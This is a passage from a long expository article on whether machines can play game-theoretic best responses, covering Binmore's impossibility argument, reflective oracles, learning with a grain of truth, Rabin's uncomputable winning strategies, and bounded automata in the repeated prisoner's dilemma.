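| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best response is a if player 2 plays a, and c if player 2 plays b. The default, b, is never a best response, so player 1's machine must stop and print a or c. Player 2 can defeat it with a machine that runs player 1's machine and plays b if the output is a, and a if the output is c. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 2 in the first case, and 0 instead of 3 in the second.

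The impossibility in this game, however, depends on an opponent that sometimes lowers its own payoff to make player 1's move wrong. Player 2 earns more from a than from b whatever player 1 does, yet when player 1's machine prints a, the opposing machine plays b and gets 2 instead of 3. If player 1 knew that player 2 always chose the more profitable action, player 1 could play a, and both would get 3.

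The copying machine's success in the Battle of the Sexes is also less useful than it seems. When it meets the contrarian, the defaults can apply only after someone declares that neither machine will ever stop. A referee might prove this for these two machines, but no mechanical referee could do so for every pair. Howard's rules impose a deadline, so an opponent could wait until just before it to print *a*, and the copying machine would run out of time.

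### Opponents that also optimise

R might seem to fail only against opponents that no player with something to gain would use. Theorists could then require R to play well only against opponents that also try to choose best responses.

Matching pennies shows how the impossibility can hold even under such a restriction. In any finite game, an opponent, O, can run the opposing machine on O's own number and, if that machine stops, look up the resulting move in the payoff table and play a best response to it. In matching pennies, O wins a dollar when the coins differ, so its best response is to show the other side, exactly as the contrarian does.

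Now suppose that R plays O. R always stops, so O stops too, and O's move is a best response to R's. If R is perfectly rational, R's move is also a best response to O's. The two moves would then form a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, but matching pennies has none.

O optimises in every game, but it can fail to stop. Requiring opponents to always stop with a best response, whatever machine they are playing, would exclude O, but it would also leave R with no opponents. The same proof, with the players' roles reversed, shows that no machine can meet this requirement as player 2 in matching pennies.

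Restricting the opponents helps in the game with three moves. A machine for player 1 that always prints *a* gives a best response to every opponent that optimises against it, because all such opponents play *a*. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that machines can act rationally in a restricted set of games against a restricted set of opponents.

### Time, stronger machines and coins

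The contrarian needs more time than R because it has to run R and then reverse the result. Suppose the rules limit the opponents' time and assign a default move to any that run out of time. A much faster version of R could then, like Howard's superior programs, run any opponent to the end and always choose a best response. But this machine is rational only against slower opponents, and the same problem arises when it plays one as fast as itself.

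A more powerful kind of computer does not avoid the problem either. Suppose R could consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given ordinary Turing machine stops. R could then predict every ordinary opponent, including those that never move. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one. If the opponents have the oracle too, one of them can be a contrarian that uses it to simulate R. The impossibility therefore comes from R and its opponents having the same powers, whatever those powers are.

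Randomisation makes a bigger difference. If R tossed a fair coin to choose its side, the contrarian's simulation of R would use a separate toss, which would match the real one only half the time. R would then break even on average instead of losing a dollar. The proof therefore applies to machines that must settle on a definite move and does not rule out a rational player that can randomise.

### Is perfect rationality an unattainable ideal?

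Binmore explains the result in the first part of *Modeling Rational Players*, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. A perfectly rational machine should presumably be able to predict its opponents perfectly, because it knows every detail of their design. A universal Turing machine can do this, but not while also playing the game. Perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal" in this sense.

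Matching pennies illustrates the difference between predicting a game and playing in it. Suppose an observer has the program texts of the contrarian and of a machine that always shows Head. The observer runs both and correctly predicts Head and Tail, because neither player's move depends on the prediction. If the observer replaces the machine that shows Head and plays to match, the contrarian starts simulating the observer. A correct prediction would then have to account for how the observer uses it.

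The assumption that some player always finds the best response leads to a contradiction, so a player who calculated better would fail too. As Markose emphasises in her account of Binmore, the failure does not come from faulty reasoning. Binmore's conclusion is stronger than the point that people make mistakes or run out of time. But it applies only to a player who must make an unrandomised best response to every possible opponent, so it is narrower than the phrase "unattainable ideal" might suggest.

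After reaching this conclusion, Binmore continued to model rational players as machines in the second part of his paper. If no machine can be perfect, a theorist has to specify which imperfect machines are playing. This fits his view that a model of a player should allow for irrational behaviour.

Rubinstein doubted that the fact that no machine is always rational justifies the study of *bounded rationality*, the branch of economics that deals with limits on people's ability to reason. He thought the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, on the size of a machine and on its ability to compute and observe. His view is persuasive for predicting how people behave, because nobody has unlimited time and few people meet an opponent who has their complete program. But Binmore was criticizing game theory's ideal of a perfectly rational player, and a machine with no practical limits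 would still fall short of that ideal.

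## On which games and opponents can machines be rational?

A machine may respond well to some opponents in some games even if it cannot do so in every case. Canning studied two players who each choose a move with an algorithm that is common knowledge. He showed that such players can act rationally if the game belongs to a natural subset of *solvable* games and the opponent's algorithm is itself rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

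If both algorithms are rational, each prints a best response to the move the other makes, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium. The two algorithms therefore cannot both be rational in a game that has no equilibrium without randomisation.

### A game that machines can solve and one that they can't

In the following game, player 1 has two moves and player 2 has three.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays middle | Player 2 plays right |
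|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 1, 5 | 1, 3 | 4, 1 |

Player 2 always gets more from middle than from right, so a rational player 2 never plays right. Once player 1 rules out right, up is better than down against both remaining moves. Player 2 can work this out too, and so plays middle, the best reply to up. The players get 2 and 4, and neither could do better by changing only their own move.

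Game theorists call this procedure *iterated deletion of dominated strategies*. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits Bernheim and Pearce with showing, in 1984, that players whose rationality is common knowledge choose only strategies that survive it. A machine can carry out the deletions from the payoff table alone, without running its opponent, so it avoids the regress in which each machine simulates the other.

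The restriction on opponents matters because the machine plays up even against a program that foolishly plays right. It then gets 0, when playing down would have earned 4.

Changing one payoff makes the game unsolvable for deterministic machines. Suppose player 1 gets 3 instead of 1 when the moves are down and middle. Player 1's best reply to middle is then down, player 2's best reply to down is left, player 1's best reply to left is up, and player 2's best reply to up is middle, so the best replies form a cycle. Right is still never a best reply for player 2. In each of the six cells, therefore, at least one machine has failed to play a best response.

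### Why each domain needs its own algorithm

Requiring rational opponents makes the definition of rationality circular, because an algorithm then counts as rational if it responds well to other rational algorithms. Sometimes more than one set of algorithms satisfies this definition. In the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match, programs that always print *a* are best responses to each other, and so are programs that always print *b*. A program that always prints *a* is therefore rational against others that do the same, but it gets 0 against one that always prints *b*.

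A program that ran its opponent and copied the result would do well against both families, but not against its own copies.

Canning showed that rationality is possible on many domains, each consisting of certain games and certain opposing algorithms. But each domain requires a particular algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. For any machine R that always stops, the contrarian that carries a stored copy of R illustrates the problem. This contrarian ignores the text it receives, so in matching pennies it shows the same side to everyone. If that side is Tail, a program that always prints Tail beats it as player 1, but R shows Head and loses. Every such R therefore loses to some opponent that a trivial program can beat.

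The idea of rationality is therefore not enough to give one general theory of rational play that a machine could follow. Such a theory would also have to include an assumption about which opponents the player will meet.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Canning's restrictions exclude matching pennies. Fallenstein and colleagues kept the game but let the machines toss coins and consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with a fresh draw each time.

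The last rule blocks the diagonal argument. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were above 1/2, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, and the oracle would always have to answer no. If *x* were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. The only consistent value is therefore 1/2. The machine still does the opposite of each answer, but the oracle is not wrong, because its answers concern probabilities.

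In matching pennies, each player's program asks the oracle one question:

- Player 1 wants to match. Its program asks about a helper machine that runs player 2's program and outputs the same side. If the oracle says that the helper shows Head more than half the time, player 1 shows Head. Otherwise it shows Tail.
- Player 2 wants to differ. Its helper runs player 1's program and outputs the other side, and player 2 follows the oracle's answer in the same way.

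Each program stops after a single answer, so neither can run forever. Suppose player 1 shows Head with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. If *q* is above 1/2, the oracle must make player 1 always show Head. Player 2's helper then always outputs Tail, so player 2 always shows Tail and *q* is 0, a contradiction. If *q* is below 1/2, player 1 always shows Tail, so player 2 always shows Head and *q* is 1, again a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2. *p* must also be 1/2, because otherwise the oracle would have to give player 2 a definite answer and *q* would be 0 or 1.

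Both players reach the game's only Nash equilibrium, though neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin, because the randomness comes from the oracle. Holmes had no particular reason to randomise in the equilibrium proportions, but here no other proportions keep the oracle's answers consistent.

For other games with two moves, the helper outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

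where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the player's expected payoffs from the two moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above 1/2 exactly when the first move is better. A player with more moves can compare two of them, then compare the winner with the third, and so on. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers these questions correctly.

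They also prove the converse, that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. The Battle of the Sexes has three equilibria: both players choose *a*, both choose *b*, or player 1 chooses *a* with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses *a* with probability 1/3. Different oracles produce different equilibria, so the theorem explains how machines can play an equilibrium, but the oracle, not the players' reasoning, determines which one.

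### Why no machine can replace the oracle

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities to all possible answers and outputs is self-consistent, but it does not show how to build an oracle.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that a diagonal argument rules out computing the oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, how likely the oracle is to say yes to a given question. We could then build a machine D as follows:

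1. D takes the question of whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
2. It calculates the oracle's probability of saying yes, with an error of at most 1/3.
3. If the result is above 1/2, D outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1.

D does not toss coins or consult the oracle, so its output is always the same. The oracle must therefore answer yes about D with probability 0 or 1, and D can tell which by calculating that probability to within 1/3. D then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which makes the oracle wrong. The earlier self-contradicting machine did not make the oracle wrong because it received only one random answer and could not calculate the probability of a yes.

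A reflective oracle can nevertheless be *limit-computable*, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that approach the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell how close they are. The program of Leike and colleagues lists all questions. At stage *k* it considers only the first *k* questions, runs each machine for at most *k* steps, and allows only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It can check in finite time whether such a partial oracle contradicts itself, and it searches for a sequence of partial oracles without contradictions.

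The result also shows that no machine can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. The oracle answers questions about what machines output, but its random answers give too little information to do so.

The answers to some finite groups of questions are computable. If the machines in the group ask only about each other and each call the oracle a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues can turn the group into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. With *n* questions and at most *B* calls per machine, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so the game for the self-contradicting machine has three.

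### When the players do not know each other's tastes

Players with a reflective oracle know the whole situation, including each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked what happens when players instead have to learn about each other from past moves. Their players may randomise and have unlimited ability to calculate.

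In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day for prizes. If both show Heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show Tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows Heads and B shows Tails, A buys B a Coke. If A shows Tails and B shows Heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player has fixed tastes that the other does not know.

Suppose first that the players care only about today's prize. If A is sure enough about B's next move to prefer one side, A will show that side for certain. If B predicts well, B will foresee this and show the other side, so A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, but a rational player randomises only when the two sides are exactly equally good.

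That almost never happens. Suppose B values the chips at 1, the Coke at 1.1 and having to buy either of A's prizes at −1. B is then indifferent only if she thinks A will show Heads with probability exactly 20/41, or about 0.488. If her forecast is 0.49, she strictly prefers Tails. Her forecast depends on the history of play, and after ten days there are only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. Her tastes could be any numbers within some range, so the probability that they make her indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero.

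James Jordan had already used this argument for short-sighted players, and Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the moves, and add a small random amount to each payoff. Whatever the players initially believe and however they learn from the moves they see, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. A player who has learned to predict can still make occasional bad forecasts, so the theorem means that at least one player's errors never become rare.

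The proof is harder for patient players because they might use complicated threats and promises without randomness. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, neither could expect to win much more than the other. Each would then have to randomise for a long stretch, since the other would exploit any predictable move. Randomising again requires them to be exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

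Under the theorem, the players' moves need not look chaotic to an outsider. Their long-run frequencies may approach the equilibrium frequencies even though the players keep mispredicting each other. The theorem is also consistent with the result about reflective oracles, because there the oracle adjusts the players' probabilities until both are exactly indifferent, and Foster and Young's players have no such mechanism.

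### A grain of truth

An earlier theorem about learning was more hopeful. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and come close to a Nash equilibrium, if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability and their initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. This means that each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using.

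This is hard to guarantee, because the opponent's strategy is itself a best response to the opponent's beliefs. The players need a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for good. A best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. If TIT-FOR-TAT is added, the best response may lie outside the set.

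Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that this problem is widespread. In repeated matching pennies, take any deterministic strategy for player 1. Player 2 could use a strategy that works out player 1's next move and shows the other side, which takes only a few extra lines of code. Player 1 would then lose a dollar every round, whereas tossing a coin would guarantee an average of 0. Player 1's strategy can be optimal only if player 1 is practically certain that player 2 will not do this. So a player who considers every simple strategy a real possibility needs a more complicated one in response, and an opponent who also expects only simple strategies may never learn to predict it. Nachbar claimed only that learning could fail in such games.

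Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. It contains every strategy that a coin-tossing machine can compute with the help of one shared reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. The best responses are in the set because machines with the oracle can compute them.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain how this avoids the two impossibility results. Nachbar assumed that if a randomised strategy is in the set, so is some deterministic strategy that always makes moves the randomised one might have made. The oracle's set violates this assumption because it includes a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle about the *t*-th machine on a list of all machines and does the opposite.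 This strategy therefore differs from every deterministic machine on the list in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument fails here because it lets payoffs vary by arbitrary real numbers, most of which no machine can compute, whereas the set of computable games is small enough for the oracle to make two moves exactly equal in value.

The second escape is less satisfying than the first. It shows that the theorems are consistent, but people's tastes need not be computable numbers, and a tiny change in them would still break an exact tie unless the oracle took it into account.

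Learning is harder if the players don't know the game either. A rational player may avoid a move that it believes could do permanent harm, and so never discover that the move is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore used *Thompson sampling*. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes players explore enough to come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable game. Their strategies can be limit-computable because the oracle can be.

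The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximise their expected payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the full solution. In repeated matching pennies, their players come close to showing each side half the time if they care little about the future, although they are not required to randomise.

Later work uses the same idea for prediction. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the oracle answers questions about a predictor that considers many possible worlds, including worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that machines with a deterministic oracle cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for their own class. A stronger oracle makes those forecasts computable, but it also creates a larger class with the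 same problem, much as in Howard's hierarchy, which has no top. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts. Kusum also constructs such a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

All of these results assume that the players share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption matters even in a single round of the Battle of the Sexes. If player 1's oracle predicts that both players will choose *a* and player 2's predicts that both will choose *b*, each player responds optimally to the move it expects, but both get 0.

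## Can best responses be computed in longer games?

The contrarian defeats a machine by running a copy of it, but in games with several moves, a machine can fail even when the opponent knows nothing about its program, because planning ahead may require something that no machine can compute. Michael Rabin found the first example in 1957, three decades before Binmore's papers.

### Rabin's three-move game

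Suppes (1958) sets out the rules of the game in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*. The game uses a computable function *g* that turns whole numbers into whole numbers, and both players know *g*.

1. Player 1 names a number *i*.
2. Player 2 sees *i* and names a number *j*.
3. Player 1 sees *j* and names a number *k*.

Player 1 wins if *g*(*k*) = *i* + *j*, and otherwise player 2 wins. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, and the game ends after three moves. Classical results by Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann imply that one of the players has a winning strategy.

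That player is player 2. If the total *i* + *j* is one of the values *g*(1), *g*(2), *g*(3) and so on, player 1 can win by naming a *k* that produces it. Otherwise no *k* works. Player 2 therefore wins by choosing *j* so that the total is a number *g* never produces, which is always possible if there are infinitely many such numbers.

Rabin chose *g* so that the list forms a *simple set*, meaning that a machine can print the list, infinitely many numbers are missing from it, and no machine can print an infinite collection of missing numbers. A list that was merely hard to check would not be enough. If it contained only even numbers, for example, player 2 could win by always making the total odd, without knowing which even numbers were on it.

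The logician Emil Post constructed the first simple set in 1944. In one version of his method, we run all machines side by side and, for each number *e*, list the first number above 2ᵉ that machine *e* prints. Any machine that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one that large, so at least one of its numbers is on the list. The list is still sparse. Only machines 1 to 19 can contribute a number below a million, so it contains at most 19 such numbers.

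Suppose a machine could follow a winning strategy for player 2, answering each *i* with *f*(*i*). We could give it 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the totals *i* + *f*(*i*). Each total is at least as large as *i*, so we would print infinitely many different numbers, all missing from the list. No machine can do that if the list is a simple set, so no machine can follow a winning strategy.

Rabin also showed that if player 2 uses the same computable strategy in every game, player 1 can find a way to beat it after finitely many games. Player 1 can try every pair of *i* and *k* in turn. At least one of player 2's totals must be on the list, so some pair eventually wins, and player 1 can then use that pair in every later game.

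Rabin, quoted in Tashiro's *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (1997), wrote that the player who can always win in theory "cannot do so in practice". This is true of a player who must win every time. But if the machine can toss coins and the list is as sparse as the one above, it can pick the total at random from a very large range. When *i* is 1 and the range is the next million numbers, it loses with probability at most 19 in a million.

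A halting oracle would give player 2 certainty, because it could determine whether a search for a given total on the list would ever stop. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, showed that some other games require much stronger oracles. In games where two players take turns naming numbers forever, the winner may need an oracle arbitrarily high in a hierarchy of increasingly strong ones, even if the rules are computable.

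### Can a machine play by backward induction?

Tashiro (1997), in *Computational Playability of Backward Induction Solutions*, simplified Rabin's example to two moves. Player 1 names a number *x*. Player 2 sees *x* and names a number *y*. Both players want low scores. Player 2 scores 0 if *y* encodes a complete record of machine *x* running with its own number as input and stopping, and 1 otherwise. A machine can compute the score for any *x* and *y* by checking the record line by line.

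Backward induction begins with player 2's reply. If there is a record for *x*, player 2 should name it, and if there is none, any number will do. Player 2 therefore has a best reply to every *x*, and player 1 can choose *x* with those replies in mind. But a machine that always found player 2's best reply would solve the halting problem. We could give it *x* and check whether its reply was a valid record. Machine *x* stops if the reply is valid and runs forever otherwise.

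Tashiro adds that no machine can decide whether a given pair of moves is the outcome of a given backward-induction solution. This can't be right as stated, since each solution has only one outcome and a machine could store it. The proof does support the claim that no machine can always decide whether *y* is a best reply to *x*.

These difficulties depend on an unlimited number of moves and on unusual payoffs. In a game with finitely many positions, such as the 100-round centipede game, a machine can always work backwards from the end. A machine can also find a best reply if player 2's score is a polynomial in *x* and *y* with rational coefficients and a lowest score exists. The highest power of *y* eventually outweighs the others, so the machine only has to search up to a limit it can calculate.

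Tashiro also gives a version with different scores in which a machine can decide whether any given pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium. One equilibrium is for both players to name 0. Backward induction is still not computable in this version, because it requires a best reply to every *x*, including those that player 1 would never name. Binmore doubted that players should reason this way about moves no rational player makes.

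### Responding to a finite automaton

Repeated games also require planning over many moves. Theorists often *discount* later rounds, so that a payoff counts δ times as much as the same payoff one round earlier, where δ is below 1. If δ is 0.9, getting 2 in every round is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Nachbar notes that with discounting, every strategy has a best response.

If the opponent is a finite automaton, the best response can be one too. Take TIT-FOR-TAT, which needs only two states, one in which it is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. Its future behaviour depends only on its current state and the moves still to come, so player 1 gains nothing by remembering anything else. Player 1 only has to choose a move for each state, which gives four possible plans. With Howard's payoffs and δ = 0.9, they are worth the following:

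| Move when TIT-FOR-TAT is about to cooperate | Move when it is about to defect | Payoffs by round | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 20 |
| C | D | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 20 |
| D | C | 3, 0, 3, 0, … | 15.8 |
| D | D | 3, 1, 1, 1, … | 12 |

There are 2ⁿ such plans against an automaton with *n* states. Another automaton with *n* states can carry out any of them by tracking the opponent's state and playing the move chosen for it.

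Finding the best plan is harder than carrying it out. A general method has to read the description of an opposing automaton of any size and compare the possible plans against it, which already number more than a million when it has 20 states. A Turing machine can always do this, but an automaton has a fixed amount of memory and will fail if the opponent is large enough. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, saw this as a conceptual difficulty for theorists who use automata to model bounded rationality, because choosing a strategy may take a more powerful machine than playing it.

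They found that the problem remains when the players are Turing machines. In many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

### A test that every machine fails

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* gives a proof for players who care about their long-run average payoff. Like Nachbar and Zame's proof, it uses a pair of sets that no machine can separate. Set A contains every machine that prints 0 when given its own number as input, and set B contains every machine that stops on its own number and prints something else. Machines that never stop on their own number are in neither set.

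Suppose a sorting machine always stopped and printed 1 for every member of A, 0 for every member of B, and either 0 or 1 for any other machine. It would then have to print 0 or 1 when given its own number. If it prints 0, it belongs to A and should have printed 1. If it prints 1, it belongs to B and should have printed 0. So no such machine exists.

Player 2 can turn this into a test. In a version for Howard's prisoner's dilemma, every tenth round is a test round, and the *n*-th test concerns machine *n*. Player 1 should play C if the machine is in A and D if it is in B. Player 2 can't check the answer immediately, but in every round it runs the machines from past tests a little further. It cooperates until one of them stops and shows that player 1's answer was wrong, and then it defects forever. A machine can play this strategy because each round takes only a limited number of steps.

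Player 1's best response is to cooperate in the tests about members of A and defect in all other rounds. This gives a payoff of 3 in ordinary rounds and at least 2 in tests, for an average of at least 2.9. After a wrong answer is discovered, player 1 gets at most 1 per round.

But no machine can avoid wrong answers. If one could, we could run it against an opponent that always cooperates and use its move in the *n*-th test to sort machine *n* correctly whenever *n* belonged to A or B. No machine can do this sorting. Every machine playing as player 1 therefore gives a wrong answer that player 2 eventually discovers, and its average payoff falls to 1 or less.

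With discounting, this test would not always work, because defecting when C is the right answer earns an extra point immediately, while the punishment may be a million rounds away. One remedy is to make both answers earn the same number of points apart from the punishment, so that even a very late punishment makes the wrong answer worse.

*Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) argues that a self-interested player 2 would play such a strategy only if it formed part of a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which remains an equilibrium after every possible history. According to *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Nachbar and Zame's strategies meet this condition. However, player 1's strategy in the equilibrium is not computable, so two machines could not play the equilibrium.

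### How close can a machine get?

When future payoffs are discounted, a machine that knows the opponent's program can come as close to a best response as we like. Nachbar describes a method that ignores the distant future. With Howard's payoffs and δ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 rounds is worth less than 0.001 in total. A machine can simulate the opponent against every sequence of 100 moves, choose the best sequence, play its first move and repeat the calculation in the next round. There are about 10³⁰ such sequences, so the method is possible only in theory, where a Turing machine has unlimited time.

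A player who doesn't know the opponent's program has a harder problem. To account for every computable strategy, a machine would need a list of programs that always choose a move and that together cover all those strategies. No machine can print such a list, because another program could read it and, in round *n*, do the opposite of the *n*-th program, so that it differs from every program on the list. Nachbar proves that in repeated matching pennies, a player who gives some weight to every computable strategy has no computable response that stays close to optimal throughout the game.

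Ignoring the distant future also fails as players become more patient. At δ = 0.999, it takes about 15,000 rounds to reduce the remainder to 0.001. If only the long-run average payoff matters, no finite number of rounds affects the result, and a best response may not exist. Knoblauch studied this case in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994). According to Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, she constructed two computable strategies, one with no best response and one with a best response but no computable one.

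A strategy of the first type can give player 1 a higher average payoff for waiting longer to cooperate. Suppose player 2 defects until player 1 first cooperates, in round *t*. From then on, player 2 defects in one round out of every *t* + 1 and cooperates in the rest. Player 1 can defect in all the later rounds and average (3*t* + 1)/(*t* + 1).

| Round in which player 1 first cooperates | Player 1's long-run average |
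|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 2.98 |
| Never | 1 |

Waiting one more round always improves the average payoff, but waiting forever gives the worst payoff. A simple machine can still get an average as close to 3 as we like by waiting long enough.

Fortnow and Whang found a strategy to which no machine can play even an approximate best response. Their payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Player 2 divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it considers one program, one earlier round and one running time. If that program would have taken exactly that long to choose the move player 1 made in that round, player 2 defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates.

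If player 1 is a machine, its own program matches its moves, so it is punished in infinitely many phases. Each phase makes up about half the game by the time it ends, which brings player 1's average down to 2.5 or less. When an average never settles, Fortnow and Whang count these recurring low points as the payoff. A player who could always act differently from the program in question would average 4, but no machine can do this for every program.

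The time Player 2's strategy needs for each move grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played. Even a fast program can therefore have a best response that no machine can approximate, even with unlimited time.

### Matching pennies becomes the easy game

In these longer games, where the opponent sees only past moves, matching pennies is easy for a best responder and the prisoner's dilemma is hard. The reverse was true in one-shot games where programs read each other's text. A player in matching pennies can win a dollar whichever side the opponent shows, so the opponent cannot reward or punish earlier moves. A machine that knows the opponent's program can compute the opponent's next move and match it in every round.

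*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* proves that, when payoffs are long-run averages, every computable strategy of the opponent has a computable best response if and only if the player's best reply earns the same amount against every opposing move. If some opposing moves let the player earn more than others do, the opponent has a computable strategy with no best response and another with a best response that no machine can play.

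In matching pennies, a machine does not even need the opponent's program if the opponent is known to be fast in the sense above. Fortnow and Whang's machine goes through a list of all such programs. It plays as if its opponent were the first program until it loses a round, then switches to the second, and so on. It eventually reaches the opponent's program, or one that behaves the same way, and never loses again.

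### Missing, uncomputable or impossible to find

The claim that a machine "cannot play a best response" can be ambiguous. Sometimes no best response exists, as with the strategy that rewards patience. Even a player with unlimited computing power could not play one in that case, because any response it chose could be improved.

In Rabin's game and in the test about A and B, a best response exists, but no program can carry it out, not even one written specifically for that opponent.

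A best response may also be easy to play but impossible to find by a general method. Suppose that player 2's program runs a machine *m* on *m*'s own number. If player 1 opens with C, player 2 defects until *m* stops and cooperates afterwards. If player 1 opens with D, player 2 cooperates until *m* stops and defects afterwards. For any particular *m*, player 1 has a very simple best response in terms of long-run averages, which is to open with C if *m* stops and D if it never does, and then always defect. But a machine that chose the right opening for every *m* would solve the halting problem. The impossibility of a universal best responder in one-shot games is similar.

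## What changes when the machines have limited memory?

In the 1980s, several game theorists studied players with much less memory than a Turing machine. Robert Aumann had suggested modelling them as finite automata in a 1981 survey of repeated games. Each player chooses an automaton before the first round, which then plays the whole game, responding only to the opponent's moves.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) distinguishes two lines of research. Abraham Neyman began one in 1985 by capping the number of states a machine may have. Ariel Rubinstein began the other in 1986 by letting players use as many states as they like but giving them a reason to use fewer.

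### A trigger strategy with two states

The trigger strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good, needs only two states:

```
start --> [Friendly: play C] -- opponent plays D --> [Punishment: play D]
           stays here while                            stays here
           the opponent plays C                        for good
```

The machine's only memory is its current state. Once it is in Punishment, it has no record of whether the opponent first defected in round 2 or round 200.

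Under Rubinstein's usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

### Counting to the last round

If both players know that the game has *N* rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. But a machine that defects only in the last round has to count the rounds. Its opponent has cooperated in every round so far, so the opponent's moves don't indicate which round it is.

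Suppose the game has four rounds and the opponent uses the trigger machine. The table shows what a player gets by cooperating until a given round and defecting from then on.

| First defection | States needed | Payoffs by round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 1, 1 | 9 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 4, 1 | 11 |
| Round 4 | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 13 |
| Never | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

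Defecting only in round 4 requires four states. The machine observes C after each of the first three rounds, so its current state alone determines its next one. With only three states, it would have to repeat a cooperating state during those rounds. It would then keep cycling through the same cooperating states and never reach the state that defects.

With a cap of three states, the best available total is therefore 12, and two trigger machines are in equilibrium. The same holds for any *N* if the cap is at least 2 and at most *N* − 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

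This equilibrium disappears when the machines have *N* states. A machine with *N* states can play any fixed list of *N* moves, so it can give a best response to any opposing machine. If each player chooses a single machine, the only equilibrium outcome is then the usual one, defection in every round.

### Neyman's password

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) goes much further, because it covers machines with far more than *N* states. The players choose their machines at random. The theorem, as stated in Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, is that for every positive whole number *k*, if *N* is large enough and both players' caps on states lie between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*^*k*, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff from constant cooperation. For *k* = 3 and a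 game of 1,000 rounds, the caps would range from 10 states to a billion, though 1,000 rounds may not be enough for the theorem to apply.

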